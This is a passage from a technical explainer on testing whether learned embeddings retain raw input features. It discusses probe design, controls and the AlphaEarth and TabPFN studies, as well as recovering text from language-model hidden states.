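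Spiridonov and colleagues still compare trained and random weights, because the difference between their scores was more stable than the scores themselves. Switching from the linear probe to the widest neural network left the sign of the difference unchanged in 18 of 20 layers. The difference typically changed by 0.010, and at most by 0.061. They therefore disregard effects smaller than about 0.01, which excludes three of the ten negative averages, those of ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet. The remaining results still do not support the idea that training generally makes a layer's input easier to recover.

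### Correlated features

A probe can recover a feature that never reached the embedding. Suppose the weather station also measures ground temperature, which has a correlation of 0.95 with air temperature, and the encoder gives ground temperature a weight of zero but preserves air temperature exactly. A linear probe can then predict ground temperature from air temperature with an $R^2$ of $0.95^2$, or about 0.90.

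None of the three controls would reveal this. The raw inputs give a high score because they include the ground temperature. An untrained network may also score well because it mixes both readings into its embedding. Shuffled targets give a score of about 0, as expected.

The simplest remedy is to predict ground temperature from the other raw features first. If they already give an R-squared of 0.90, the same score from the embedding is no evidence that the ground sensor's reading reached the embedding. The experimenter can then add the embedding to the other features and see whether the score improves. If it rises from 0.90 to 0.97, the embedding explains 70% of the variance that the other features could not.

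This method is called *conditional probing*. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) used it to test whether a language model's internal states reveal which of an AI agent's actions depend on earlier ones. Five numbers describing the positions of the actions gave an AUROC of 0.792 without any language model. Internal states from a model with random weights scored 0.755 by themselves, well above the chance level of 0.5, but adding such states to the five position numbers lowered the score to 0.738. Overfitting is the likely reason, because the states added 10,240 numbers and the study had only 105 records of agents at work. A drop like this therefore doesn't prove that the added numbers contain no information.

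Another option is to use as the target only the part of ground temperature that the other features don't predict. The experimenter fits a model on the training data to predict ground temperature from the other features, then subtracts the predictions from the actual values. The model should be flexible enough to capture curved relations, or some of the remainder will still be predictable from air temperature.

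The choice of inputs for this second probe matters. The table shows the best linear scores in the example.

| Contents of the embedding | $R^2$ for ground temperature | $R^2$ for the leftover, from the embedding | $R^2$ for the leftover, from the embedding and air temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature only | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Ground temperature only | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

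The middle row shows that a probe given only the embedding can score misleadingly low. The embedding contains the ground temperature exactly but scores 0.10. The leftover is the ground temperature minus a multiple of the air temperature, and the embedding doesn't contain the air temperature. Giving the probe the air temperature as well solves the problem. A linear probe suits this task better than a single tree because the leftover is a weighted sum of the two readings.

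The most direct remedy is to vary the features independently. The experimenter can shuffle the ground temperatures among the cases before running the encoder and then try to recover the shuffled values. Air temperature no longer predicts ground temperature, so if the embedding contains no information about the ground sensor's reading, the score will fall from 0.90 to about 0. In the shuffled-target control, by contrast, the encoder still receives the original readings.

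Shuffling inputs can create impossible weather, such as frozen ground under air at 35 degrees, and the encoder may respond to it in ways it never would to real data. Shuffling only among days with similar air temperatures is more realistic but leaves less variation to recover. A simulator can produce realistic combinations if it allows the features to vary separately. Another useful check is to change only the ground temperature and compare the embeddings before and after. If they are identical in every case, the embedding contains nothing from that sensor.

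### Predicting the embedding from the features

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) run the probe in the opposite direction. Their *encoding probe* predicts a model's internal representation from known features. They fit a linear probe with all the features, refit it without one group, and measure how much the unexplained variance, $1 - R^2$, increases. The increase is that group's contribution beyond what the remaining features can explain.

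In the weather example, removing ground temperature would not make the embedding harder to predict, because air temperature alone accounts for everything the encoder kept. If the encoder had kept information from both temperatures, each could partly replace the other as a predictor, so it helps to remove them together as well as separately.

Shen and colleagues applied this method to the text model BERT and to versions of the speech model wav2vec2, using features that described sound, phonetics, speaker identity, grammar and word meaning. In the basic version of wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Both figures weight all classes equally and come from the best layer for each task. Yet removing the phonetic features made the representation harder to predict than removing speaker identity did, which shows that a feature can be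 easy to recover and still account for little of an embedding's variation.

Training for a particular task changed these contributions. After Shen and colleagues trained wav2vec2 to identify speakers, speaker identity accounted for almost all the variation that the features could explain in its top layers. An ordinary probe could still predict speech sounds from those layers better than the baseline. In a version trained to transcribe speech, speaker identity contributed less than in the basic model but could still be recovered.

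The correlation between grammar and word meaning had raised doubts about earlier probes for grammar. Shen and colleagues found that word meaning contributed more, but removing grammar also increased the unexplained variance in BERT and in both speech models they tested for it. The information about grammar was therefore more than a by-product of word identity, as far as their word vectors and linear probe could measure.

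Removing features also gives the probe fewer inputs, which alone could lower its score. Shen and colleagues checked this by shuffling a group of features instead of removing it, and got almost the same results. Comparisons between groups of different sizes are less reliable. The researchers used 100 numbers to describe word meaning and 25 to describe sound. When they compressed the word-meaning features to 25 numbers, the contribution of those features fell to about 57% of its original size. It is fairer to compare the same group's contribution in two models.

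Predicting the embedding can also separate trained networks from random ones when ordinary probes can't. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a linear probe recovered the two hidden numbers almost perfectly from wide networks, whether trained or random. When the hidden numbers were used to predict the network's output instead, they explained 99% of the variance in a trained network if training penalised large weights, 78% without the penalty, and only about 20% in the random network. The rest of the variation in the random network's output consisted of curved functions of the same two numbers, so a low score in this direction doesn't mean that the embedding contains other information.

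## What have such tests found in real models?

The closest published cases to the tree test use AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarises a year of satellite data for each 10-metre square of land in 64 numbers. El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*, used ridge regression and random forests to predict satellite measurements of Moroccan farmland from those numbers. The median held-out R² was about 0.9 for three-year averages but only 0.2 for the timing of the highest value. Rahman (2026), in *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, predicted 26 environmental variables across the United States. The random forest's R² ranged from 0.97 for air temperature to 0.15 for flow accumulation, a measure of how much land drains through a point.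 How to interpret these scores depends on whether AlphaEarth received the variable as an input.

### What goes into AlphaEarth

The encoder in *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) takes images from three satellite programmes. Sentinel-2 measures brightness in blue, green, red, near-infrared and shortwave-infrared light. Landsat 8 and 9 measure similar bands and heat. Sentinel-1 sends out radar pulses, which pass through cloud, and records the echoes. The encoder receives no latitude or longitude.

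During training, small decoder networks take a pixel's embedding and a date and learn to reproduce a satellite image that Brown and colleagues withheld from the encoder. Other decoders learn to reproduce data that the encoder never receives, including elevation, laser-measured tree height, and monthly air temperature, dew point and precipitation. Google also trained the model behind its published embeddings to reproduce a map of US crops.

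A probe's target can therefore have any of four relations to the model.

| Relation to AlphaEarth | Examples |
|---|---|
| Input | Brightness in the red band, strength of the radar echo |
| Computed from inputs | Vegetation indices, averages over time |
| Training target only | Elevation, air temperature, precipitation |
| Neither | Soil carbon, population density |

Only inputs and quantities computed entirely from them are certain to allow a perfect score. Brown and colleagues trained the embedding to predict elevation, so a high score for elevation mostly confirms that the training worked. A high score for soil carbon has to come from a correlation with something the satellites can measure.

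The decoders also reward embeddings that preserve the inputs, so high scores are expected from AlphaEarth. Those scores are a poor guide to networks trained only to classify or forecast.

### Linear probes and forests on Moroccan farmland

El Moussaoui and colleagues used ground surveys of 10,383 fields in six farming regions. For each field, they collected 34 satellite variables every month from January 2023 to December 2025. The variables were brightness in several bands, radar measurements, and indices such as NDVI, which compares near-infrared with red light to measure how green the vegetation is. They reduced the 36 monthly values of each variable to eight summaries, giving 272 targets per field. They then fitted a ridge regression and a random forest to predict each target from the field's 64-number embedding.

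| Summary of the 36 months | Median held-out $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 |
| 10th percentile | 0.85 |
| 90th percentile | 0.81 |
| Minimum | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.73 |
| Maximum minus minimum | 0.63 |
| Timing of the maximum | 0.20 |

The medians exclude two Sentinel-2 indices with numerically unstable values. Each score comes from whichever probe did better on that target, so the results look slightly better than they would with either probe alone.

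Among the averages, inputs and quantities computed from inputs scored about equally well.

| Three-year average | Relation to AlphaEarth | Held-out $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First shortwave-infrared band, either satellite | Input | 0.93 |
| Radar echo, VH (sent vertically, received horizontally) | Input | 0.92 |
| Radar echo, VV (sent and received vertically) | Input | 0.85 |
| Moisture index, Landsat | Computed from inputs | 0.93 |
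| NDVI, Landsat | Computed from inputs | 0.91 |
| NDVI, Sentinel-2 | Computed from inputs | 0.90 |
| Ratio of VH to VV | Computed from inputs | 0.88 |
| Second shortwave-infrared band, either satellite | Not an input | 0.93 |

(The paper's own table prints 0.20 for Sentinel-2 NDVI, but the text gives 0.90 twice, and 0.90 also fits the order of the rows.)

The last row is a real example of a correlated feature. Brown and colleagues list only one shortwave-infrared band per satellite among the inputs, but the probes recovered the other one just as well, probably because the two bands rise and fall together.

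Even the bands marked as inputs only approximate what the encoder received. AlphaEarth's optical images record light as it reaches the satellite, but El Moussaoui and colleagues used images corrected for atmospheric effects. The encoder's images and the targets also cover different periods, so the encoder may never have received some of the missing 7%.

Ridge regression beat the forest for 30 of the 32 averages. The forest won in all three timing examples the paper lists, with R² scores of 0.23 for Sentinel-2 NDVI, 0.20 for Landsat NDVI and 0.15 for the VV radar echo. So the forest's reported wins are mostly on targets that neither probe predicted well. El Moussaoui and colleagues give only the winner's score, so the size of the forest's losses is unknown.

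One would expect a linear probe to have an advantage if AlphaEarth spreads each measurement over many coordinates, and the correlations support this. The coordinate that best follows Sentinel-2's first shortwave-infrared band has a rank correlation of 0.60 with it. If the relation is roughly linear, that coordinate explains about 36% of the band's variance, compared with 93% for all 64 coordinates together. A single shallow tree would probably do much worse than either probe, because it could use only a few coordinates.

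### Did the embedding lose the timing?

El Moussaoui and colleagues conclude that AlphaEarth preserves the typical state of a field much better than the timing of its seasons. Their measure of timing weakens this conclusion. They define timing as the position of the highest value among all 36 months, so it depends on which of the three years had the highest peak, but the embedding summarises a single year.

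If the peaks are spread evenly over the 36 months, the variance of their position is $(36^2 - 1)/12$, or about 108, while the variance of the month within a year is $(12^2 - 1)/12$, or about 12. A probe that predicted the month exactly but had no information about the year would have an R-squared of only 12/108, or 0.11. The embedding may contain some information about the year, for example if its own year was unusually green. Still, a score of 0.2 is compatible with an embedding that records the season well. Predicting the peak month within the embedding's own year, as a sine and cosine, would be a fairer test.

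Independent evidence also suggests that annual embeddings are imprecise about dates. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, tested embeddings from AlphaEarth and Tessera, a similar product with 128 numbers per pixel, against radar alerts that date forest clearings in the Amazon to the day. From 17,014 cleared plots, they concluded that the remaining uncertainty about dates comes from summarising a whole year at once. But crops, unlike forest clearings, follow a cycle that repeats every year, and AlphaEarth's decoders have to reproduce images for particular dates, so training somewhat favours embeddings that keep the seasonal cycle.

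The scores for all 272 targets may be lower in a farming region that the probes have never seen, because some test fields may have been next to fields used to train the probes. El Moussaoui and colleagues describe their test cases as independent holdout samples, but they don't mention keeping neighbouring fields on the same side of the split. Their fields average about 1.7 hectares, and AlphaEarth's training images cover squares 1.28 kilometres wide, large enough for more than 90 such fields, so the embeddings of neighbouring fields draw on much of the same imagery.

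### Environmental variables across the United States

Rahman used 12.1 million samples from the contiguous United States, covering 2017 to 2023. The 26 targets come from other satellites, climate records, soil maps and similar sources. None is a raw input, but several measure the same quantity as one of AlphaEarth's training targets.

| Variable | Relation to AlphaEarth | Forest $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
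| Mean air temperature | Similar to a training target | 0.97 |
| Dew point | Similar to a training target | 0.97 |
| Elevation | Similar to a training target | 0.96 |
| Daytime surface temperature | Similar to an input | 0.96 |
| NDVI | Similar to a quantity computed from inputs | 0.94 |
| Annual precipitation | Similar to a training target | 0.83 |
| Night-time lights | Neither | 0.58 |
| Population density | Neither | 0.56 |
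| Flow accumulation | Neither | 0.15 |

An R² of 0.97 means a typical error of 17% of the standard deviation. Twelve of the 26 variables scored above 0.90 with the forest. A follow-up by Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026), *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, gives the number as 14, but that count is for a different probe, a transformer that Rahman trained to predict all 26 variables together. The transformer scored higher than the forest on every variable. R² rose from 0.83 to 0.92 for annual precipitation and from 0.63 to 0.78 for the wettest month's precipitation. The forest's scores therefore understate how much information the embedding contains, especially about rainfall.

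Rahman did not report R² for a linear probe, so we can't tell from these results whether ridge regression would have beaten the forest here too. The follow-up gives a reason to expect that it would not have. When Rahman, Barrett and Last fitted ridge probes to the whole country, to regions and to small neighbourhoods, the weights that best predicted a variable changed considerably from place to place. A single set of weights may therefore work better for Moroccan farmland than for a territory that ranges from deserts to wet forests.

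Aspect, the direction a slope faces, scored only 0.30. Rahman attributes this to the 1-kilometre scale of the data, which is too coarse for single hillsides. Google publishes the embeddings at 10 metres, so they may contain information about aspect that this test missed. If the target was a plain number of degrees, the jump from 360 to 0 at north would also have lowered the score. Young and Keshav found a pattern in the embeddings of a different model, Tessera, that occurs mainly on south-facing slopes. Of the pixels where the pattern was active, 91% faced south, compared with 55% of the whole area. This shows that embeddings of this kind can record aspect at a fine scale.

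Rahman also tried to label the individual coordinates, linking one to precipitation and another to surface temperature, for example. The forest's importance scores and the rank correlations gave the same main variable for only 11 of the 64 coordinates. No coordinate had the same label under all three methods once Rahman added the transformer, although the abstract describes the strongest relationships as converging. Google's documentation advises users to treat the 64 numbers as a whole because they "are not independently interpretable". The R² values are much stronger evidence than the labels, since they don't depend on which coordinate holds the information.

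### Could location alone explain the scores?

Testing on a random split of geographical data is very easy. Rahman's grid points are about 2.75 kilometres apart, and each appears once for every year, so most test cases have near-copies in the training set.

*Spatial block validation* removes most of these near-copies:

1. Divide the map into blocks. Rahman's measure 2° by 2°, or about 220 kilometres from north to south, and each has room for 6,400 grid points.
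2. Put every sample from a block into the same fold, whatever its year.
3. Fit the probe without that fold, score it on the held-out blocks, and compare the result with the score from a random split.

The transformer's average score fell by only 0.017. The drop was 0.002 for elevation and NDVI, but 0.083 for runoff and 0.066 for the wettest month's precipitation. Rahman also repeated the test on ten of the variables using the forest, whose average score fell by 0.009. All ten still scored above 0.83.

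These small drops show that the probes don't rely mainly on memorising nearby places. Rahman also concludes that the embeddings encode physical structure rather than exploiting proximity, but the test is not strict enough to establish that. About a fifth of a block's grid points lie within 11 kilometres of the next block, which is usually in the training set. Larger blocks, or an empty strip around each one, would reduce this problem, but a probe could still use gradients that cross the whole country. If the embedding revealed a place's approximate latitude, a probe could estimate the temperature in a block left out of training from the blocks to its north and south.

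AlphaEarth could reveal latitude without receiving it, because vegetation, soil and snow look different from region to region. Training on climate data makes the model more likely to use such clues. Brown and colleagues found that, for identifying tree types in the United States, AlphaEarth needed about 100 times as many training observations to match SatCLIP, a model that learns from locations. They suspect this is because AlphaEarth receives no coordinates and has to learn climate gradients from the images.

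The most direct control is to train the same forest on latitude and longitude alone, using the same blocks. If it scores 0.95 for temperature and the embedding scores 0.97, location is enough to get nearly all of the embedding's score. If it scores only 0.60, the embedding must contain much more than a rough position. Training a third forest on the location and embedding together would show how much the embedding adds. Rahman's results include no such comparison.

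Brown and colleagues ran a location control in their own evaluation of AlphaEarth. For surface emissivity, which describes how well the ground radiates heat, AlphaEarth had an R² of 0.72, while location, with or without elevation, scored at most 0.5. For evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants release into the air, AlphaEarth scored 0.58 and no other method exceeded 0.2. The gaps are large, but the probes were linear models and nearest neighbours trained on small samples. With millions of samples, a forest could learn a detailed map from latitude and longitude, so the control has to be repeated at the scale of Rahman's data.

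A stricter test is to compute R² within each place, as with the weather stations. Suppose average temperatures differ between places with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and vary from year to year at each place with a standard deviation of 0.7 degrees. An embedding that contained only each place's long-term average would score 0.98 overall, slightly more than Rahman's forest. Within places, the same embedding could not score above 0, because the long-term average is the same every year. This test is impossible for elevation, which hardly changes.

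In Rahman's check of stability over time, the pattern of correlations between coordinates and variables was nearly the same in all seven years, with an average correlation of 0.963 between years. An embedding that recorded only permanent differences between places would produce the same result, so the check can't rule out that explanation. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Foundations Embeddings for Wildfire Susceptibility Mapping* (2026) describes a design that avoids part of the problem by fitting a separate small neural network for each year. A probe fitted this way can't copy a place's value from another year, but it can still copy values from neighbouring places.

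Young and Keshav provide the clearest evidence that such embeddings contain more than location, again from Tessera. They rewrote each embedding as a combination of a few learned patterns, one of which was active mainly on cornfields. Farmers in the American Midwest often alternate between corn and soy. On land that switched from corn to soy in 2021, the share of pixels where the corn pattern was active fell from 82% in 2020 to 5%. The share stayed nearly constant on land that grew corn in both years. Location cannot explain the drop, because each field's location was the same in both years. Young and Keshav also found that AlphaEarth separates the two crops better than Tessera does, but small fires followed by quick regrowth are detectable only in Tessera. A readout from one model is therefore not a reliable guide to the other, even though both learned from largely the same satellite observations.

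### A model for tables

TabPFN is a transformer that takes table rows with known answers and predicts the answers for new rows, without further training. Inside the network, each value in a row has its own vector, and so does the answer. For a new row, the answer's vector starts from a dummy value, and the network updates it layer by layer using the rest of the table.

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, tested whether the inputs can be read from the answer's vector. They generated tables with three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the answer

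$$z = a \cdot b + c.$$

Gupta and colleagues took the answer's vector at each layer for the test rows and trained probes to predict $a$, $b$, $c$ and the product $a \cdot b$. R² was very high by layer 5 and stayed very high until it dropped at the last layer. They used linear probes in the neighbouring experiments but do not say which type they used in this one.

The vector starts from a dummy value, so the network must have moved information about the inputs into it. The predicted answer alone could not produce these scores. Suppose the three inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The product $ab$ then also has variance 1, so $c$ accounts for half of the variance in the answer $z$, and a linear probe could predict $c$ from $z$ with an R² of 0.5. But no probe could predict $a$ from $z$, because reversing the signs of both $a$ and $b$ leaves $z$ unchanged.

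A second experiment shows that such a result may apply only narrowly. Gupta and colleagues tried to recover the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from tables that followed $z = \alpha x + \beta y$. When they gave TabPFN each table separately and pooled the internal vectors, the probes did poorly even on their training data. When they combined all the tables into one, with an extra column marking which weights applied, the probes did well. They suspect that the successful probes identified each row's group instead of reading the weights. They did not run this comparison for raw inputs, but their result is a reason to test an input probe on a table it was not trained on.

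Gupta and colleagues also added extra hidden layers to the probes for the weights and the product, which lowered R². They interpret this drop as evidence that the network represents these quantities linearly. But a larger probe can still learn the same linear rule, so the drop more likely reflects overfitting or difficulties in training. The good scores of the simplest probes are better evidence of a linear representation. The results from Morocco were similar, as a weighted sum of all 64 coordinates was usually enough.

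TabPFN and AlphaEarth differ most in their last-layer scores. TabPFN's last layer only has to produce an answer, and the inputs become harder to read there. AlphaEarth's encoder ends with 64 numbers, from which the decoders must reconstruct satellite images, so training still rewards keeping the inputs. The experiments also differ in how easily the probe can infer one input from the others. It cannot do so when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent, but elevation, temperature, vegetation and location are closely related in any real landscape.

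## Does a low score mean the feature is gone?

A low held-out R² can have three explanations. The embedding may lack the information, it may hold the information in a form that this kind of probe cannot extract, or the probe may have had too few training cases to learn how to extract it. Only the first would mean that the encoder lost the feature.

### A feature that a shallow tree misses

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates,

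$$e_1 = x + s, \qquad e_2 = s,$$

where $x$ is the raw feature, with a variance of 1, and $s$ is some stronger signal, with a variance of 100. Both are Gaussian and independent of each other. A linear probe recovers $x$ exactly by subtracting $e_2$ from $e_1$.

Neither coordinate predicts $x$ well alone. The second is independent of $x$. The first has a variance of 101, to which $x$ contributes only 1, so the best prediction any function of $e_1$ can make is $e_1/101$, with an R² of 1/101, or about 0.01.

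A tree can use both coordinates, but it compares each one with a fixed threshold, never with the other coordinate. With four leaves and unlimited data, it splits $e_1$ at 0 and then splits each side on $e_2$. Only about 6% of cases reach the two leaves that help predict $x$, and the score is about 0.06. To reach 0.9, the tree has to cut the narrow band where the coordinates nearly agree into small boxes, which takes roughly 400 leaves.

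Now remove $e_2$ from the embedding. Most of the information about $x$ is then really gone, but the small tree's score hardly changes.

| Probe | R² from $e_1$ and $e_2$ | R² from $e_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with 4 leaves | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Tree with about 400 leaves | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 0.01 |

Changing $x$ still changes $e_1$ after the removal, so a feature that affects an embedding may not be recoverable from it. Two inputs with different values of $x$ but the same embedding prove that information about $x$ was lost. Here, $x = 1$ with $s = 0$ gives the same $e_1$ as $x = 0$ with $s = 1$.

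Preparing the data can also hide the feature. After standardising, the linear solution needs weights of about 10 and −10, which ridge regression penalises heavily. If the penalty on the squared weights is 5% of the number of training cases, the linear score falls from 1 to 0.17. Converting the embedding to principal components makes $x$ easier for a tree to recover, because the second component is almost a pure copy of $x$. A four-leaf tree fitted to the components scores 0.88. But the second component accounts for only 0.25% of the embedding's variance, so an experimenter who kept just enough components to explain 98% of the variance would discard $x$ before fitting any probe.

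Even the right kind of probe can fail if it has too little training data. If the embedding has 62 more coordinates unrelated to $x$, an ordinary linear probe has 65 numbers to fit, including the constant. It finds the exact solution with 65 training cases, but with only 50, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and most of them predict new cases badly.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show that the amount of data can reverse a comparison between two embeddings. In their example, each input is a string of $d$ bits, and the target is whether a fixed selection of those bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a noisy copy of the target that is right, say, 90% of the time, and the other is the string itself. A probe on the noisy copy is 90% accurate from the start.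 A probe on the string does little better than guessing with far fewer than $d$ examples, but $d$ linearly independent examples are enough to work out the rule exactly.

### One-to-one encoders

An encoder that gives every input a different embedding loses no information in principle, however scrambled its output looks. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, almost always give different inputs different embeddings. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers prompts exactly.

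The proof takes two different prompts and considers the squared distance between the vectors that the model computes at their last tokens. This distance is a *real-analytic* function of the model's weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in it. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the two vectors differ. They then show that a step of gradient descent cannot map a region of positive volume into the thin set, so the vectors still differ after training.

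The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, smooth activation functions, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. An engineer could build a model that gives two different prompts the same last-token vector, for instance by giving two tokens the same input vector. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair that shared a last-token vector. They conclude that if probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing".

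That conclusion is too broad for raw features in general. Prompts are discrete, and a finite number of them can easily map to distinct points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Weather readings are continuous, so any continuous encoder that turns 100 independent readings into 64 coordinates must give some different inputs the same embedding. Many encoders also use ReLU, which *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) places outside the formal scope of the argument. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a whole range of inputs, so different inputs can produce the same output without any coincidence. The theorem also concerns the last token's vector, so it gives no direct guarantee for an average over tokens.

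Computers also store numbers with limited precision. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) proves that a transformer with precision $\varepsilon$ can distinguish at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

inputs, where $m$ is the number of input vectors, $d$ is their length and $r$ limits their size. With hundreds of dimensions this is an astronomical number, so the limit alone doesn't show that ordinary prompts collide.

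Von Strauss looked for collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models and found none among the sampled prompts at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding activations to 4 bits produced a small number, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights. Rounding activations merges nearby vectors, while a model with rounded weights can still give every prompt its own vector. Von Strauss also found that as prompts grew longer, the hardest pairs to separate came closer together relative to the number of tokens in which they differed. Rounding can also lower the score for small features. In the earlier example, rounding $e_1$ and $e_2$ to whole numbers lowers the best linear score from 1 to about 0.86.

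The theorem holds even for random weights, so we can't infer much about what a network learned from the fact that it is one-to-one. Spiridonov and colleagues faced this problem when they compared R² with the exact amount of information retained about black-and-white patches of nine pixels, which have only 512 possible values. Encoders without noise would all preserve everything, so they added noise to the outputs to make the encoders differ. The rank correlation between R² and the information retained was 0.85 for a linear probe, 0.90 with a small neural network added, and 0.97 for the best possible decoder.

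*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical definition, in which a model counts as invertible if someone can find an inverse. Invertibility then depends on what a particular reader can recover from the embedding, not just on what the embedding contains.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a formula. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original text, but a reader without the key can learn almost nothing from it. Their measure therefore depends on a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use. Each predictor $f$ takes an embedding $Z$ and returns a probability distribution for the feature $X$. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best predictor in the family:

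$$H_{\mathcal V}(X \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[Z](X)\big].$$

Write $H_{\mathcal V}(X \mid \varnothing)$ for the same quantity when the predictor receives no embedding. The *usable information* is the difference,

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to X) = H_{\mathcal V}(X \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(X \mid Z).$$

If the family contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

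R-squared follows from a particular choice of family. Let each predictor return a Gaussian distribution with mean $g(Z)$ and a fixed variance of ½. Its surprise is then

$$-\log f[Z](X) = (X - g(Z))^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \pi.$$

The constant cancels in the subtraction. Without the embedding, the best $g$ is the feature's mean, which leaves the variance $\sigma^2$. With the embedding, the best $g$ leaves the smallest mean squared error that the family allows, so

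$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to X) = \sigma^2 - \text{MSE} = \sigma^2 R^2.$$

Xu and colleagues prove this for linear functions $g$. The same steps work for trees with a fixed maximum number of leaves, so a tree's R² is the information usable by such trees, expressed as a share of the feature's variance. If the Gaussian's variance is also fitted, the formula instead gives $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - R^2)$, the same expression as the earlier minimum for mutual information.

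In the example with $x$ and $s$, usable information is 1 for linear predictors and close to 0 for four-leaf trees. Mutual information is infinite because the embedding determines a continuous quantity exactly.

Usable information can increase from one layer to the next. For example, if the next layer computes $e_1 - e_2$, even a small tree can predict $x$ from that single coordinate.

The definition of usable information uses the best predictor in the family, but an experimenter only has one fitted to a limited sample, so a measured R² can be negative even though usable information cannot. Xu and colleagues prove that the gap between the estimate and the true value typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of cases, and that the guarantee is weaker for more complex families.

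### Should the probe be simple or strong?

Researchers disagree about whether to use simple or complex probes. Some prefer simple probes because their success is evidence about the embedding itself. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, when only a complex probe succeeds, the property may be encoded in a nonlinear form, or the probe may be computing it from other features. The second explanation is less likely with a simple probe. Simple probes may also be enough for comparisons. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found in preliminary experiments that nonlinear probes were more accurate overall but led to the same conclusions as linear ones.

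Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the strongest probe available. Any probe's performance gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the embedding and the feature. The best probe gives the tightest bound, so using a deliberately weak one underestimates how much information the embedding contains. They reject the distinction between a probe that learns the task and an embedding that encodes the answer, because a probe can only learn to predict the answer if the embedding contains information about it.

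Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of their position. If every sentence has a unique set of embeddings, those embeddings contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would measure a fact about language and nothing about the model. They therefore suggest that future work focus on how easily a probe can extract the information, and they accept that simple probes may help to show this.

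Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues also show that a strong probe doesn't remove the problem of limited data. They predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from the embeddings of the language model BERT and from those of fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks and kept the one that did best on validation data. BERT's embeddings should contain at least as much information as fastText's, since they identify the word as well as its context. But they appeared to contain more in only five languages, and in Turkish they appeared to contain 0.13 bits less. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the impossible negative differences to finite training sets.

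The right probe for a raw feature depends on the claim. A claim that the feature is missing calls for the strongest probe one can train, because a weak probe's failure is poor evidence. A probe might compute the answer itself, but this is less of a concern here than with grammar, since the target is one of the network's own inputs and the probe has to get it from the embedding, either directly or through correlated features. A claim that the feature is easy to read calls for a simple probe, because a neural network's success would not show that. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) finds no consensus on probe complexity and reports both linear and neural-network results, which is a sensible default.

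A stronger probe does not always score higher. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that a linear probe scored 0.560 on one of the tasks where it did badly, and a neural network scored 0.525. The paper concludes that its result did not come from restricting the probe to linear functions. This makes the feature's absence more plausible but does not prove it, because another kind of decoder might still recover the feature.

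### What strong decoders recover from text

Work on text embeddings shows how much the decoder can lower a score. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* tried to recover ten-token prompts from the vectors in the last layer of GPT-2, a small language model. For each token, its method adjusts a trial input vector until the model's output comes close to the target, then tests the nearest real tokens. The settings below differ in how long this search runs and how many tokens it tests.

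| Maximum search steps | Maximum tokens tested | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

The three runs used the same model and between 100 and 450 prompts, all from the same collection of web text. SIPIT recovered 100% in a comparison on 100 such prompts. The vectors therefore contained the information, and the failures in the first row came from the search.

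This decoder's output can also be checked by feeding the recovered text back into the model. Correct text reproduces the target vectors almost exactly, while a wrong token causes a clear mismatch at its position and all later ones. A decision tree can't be checked this way because it predicts only one feature, and the check requires the whole input.

Recovering text from a single vector for the whole passage is harder. *Vec2text* uses one trained network to guess the text and a second to correct the guess. After each correction, it embeds the new text and compares that embedding with the target. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) report that vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its strongest published setting. They trained it for three embedding models on about 8.8 million short web passages and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, allowing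 up to five corrections.

| Exact recovery | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
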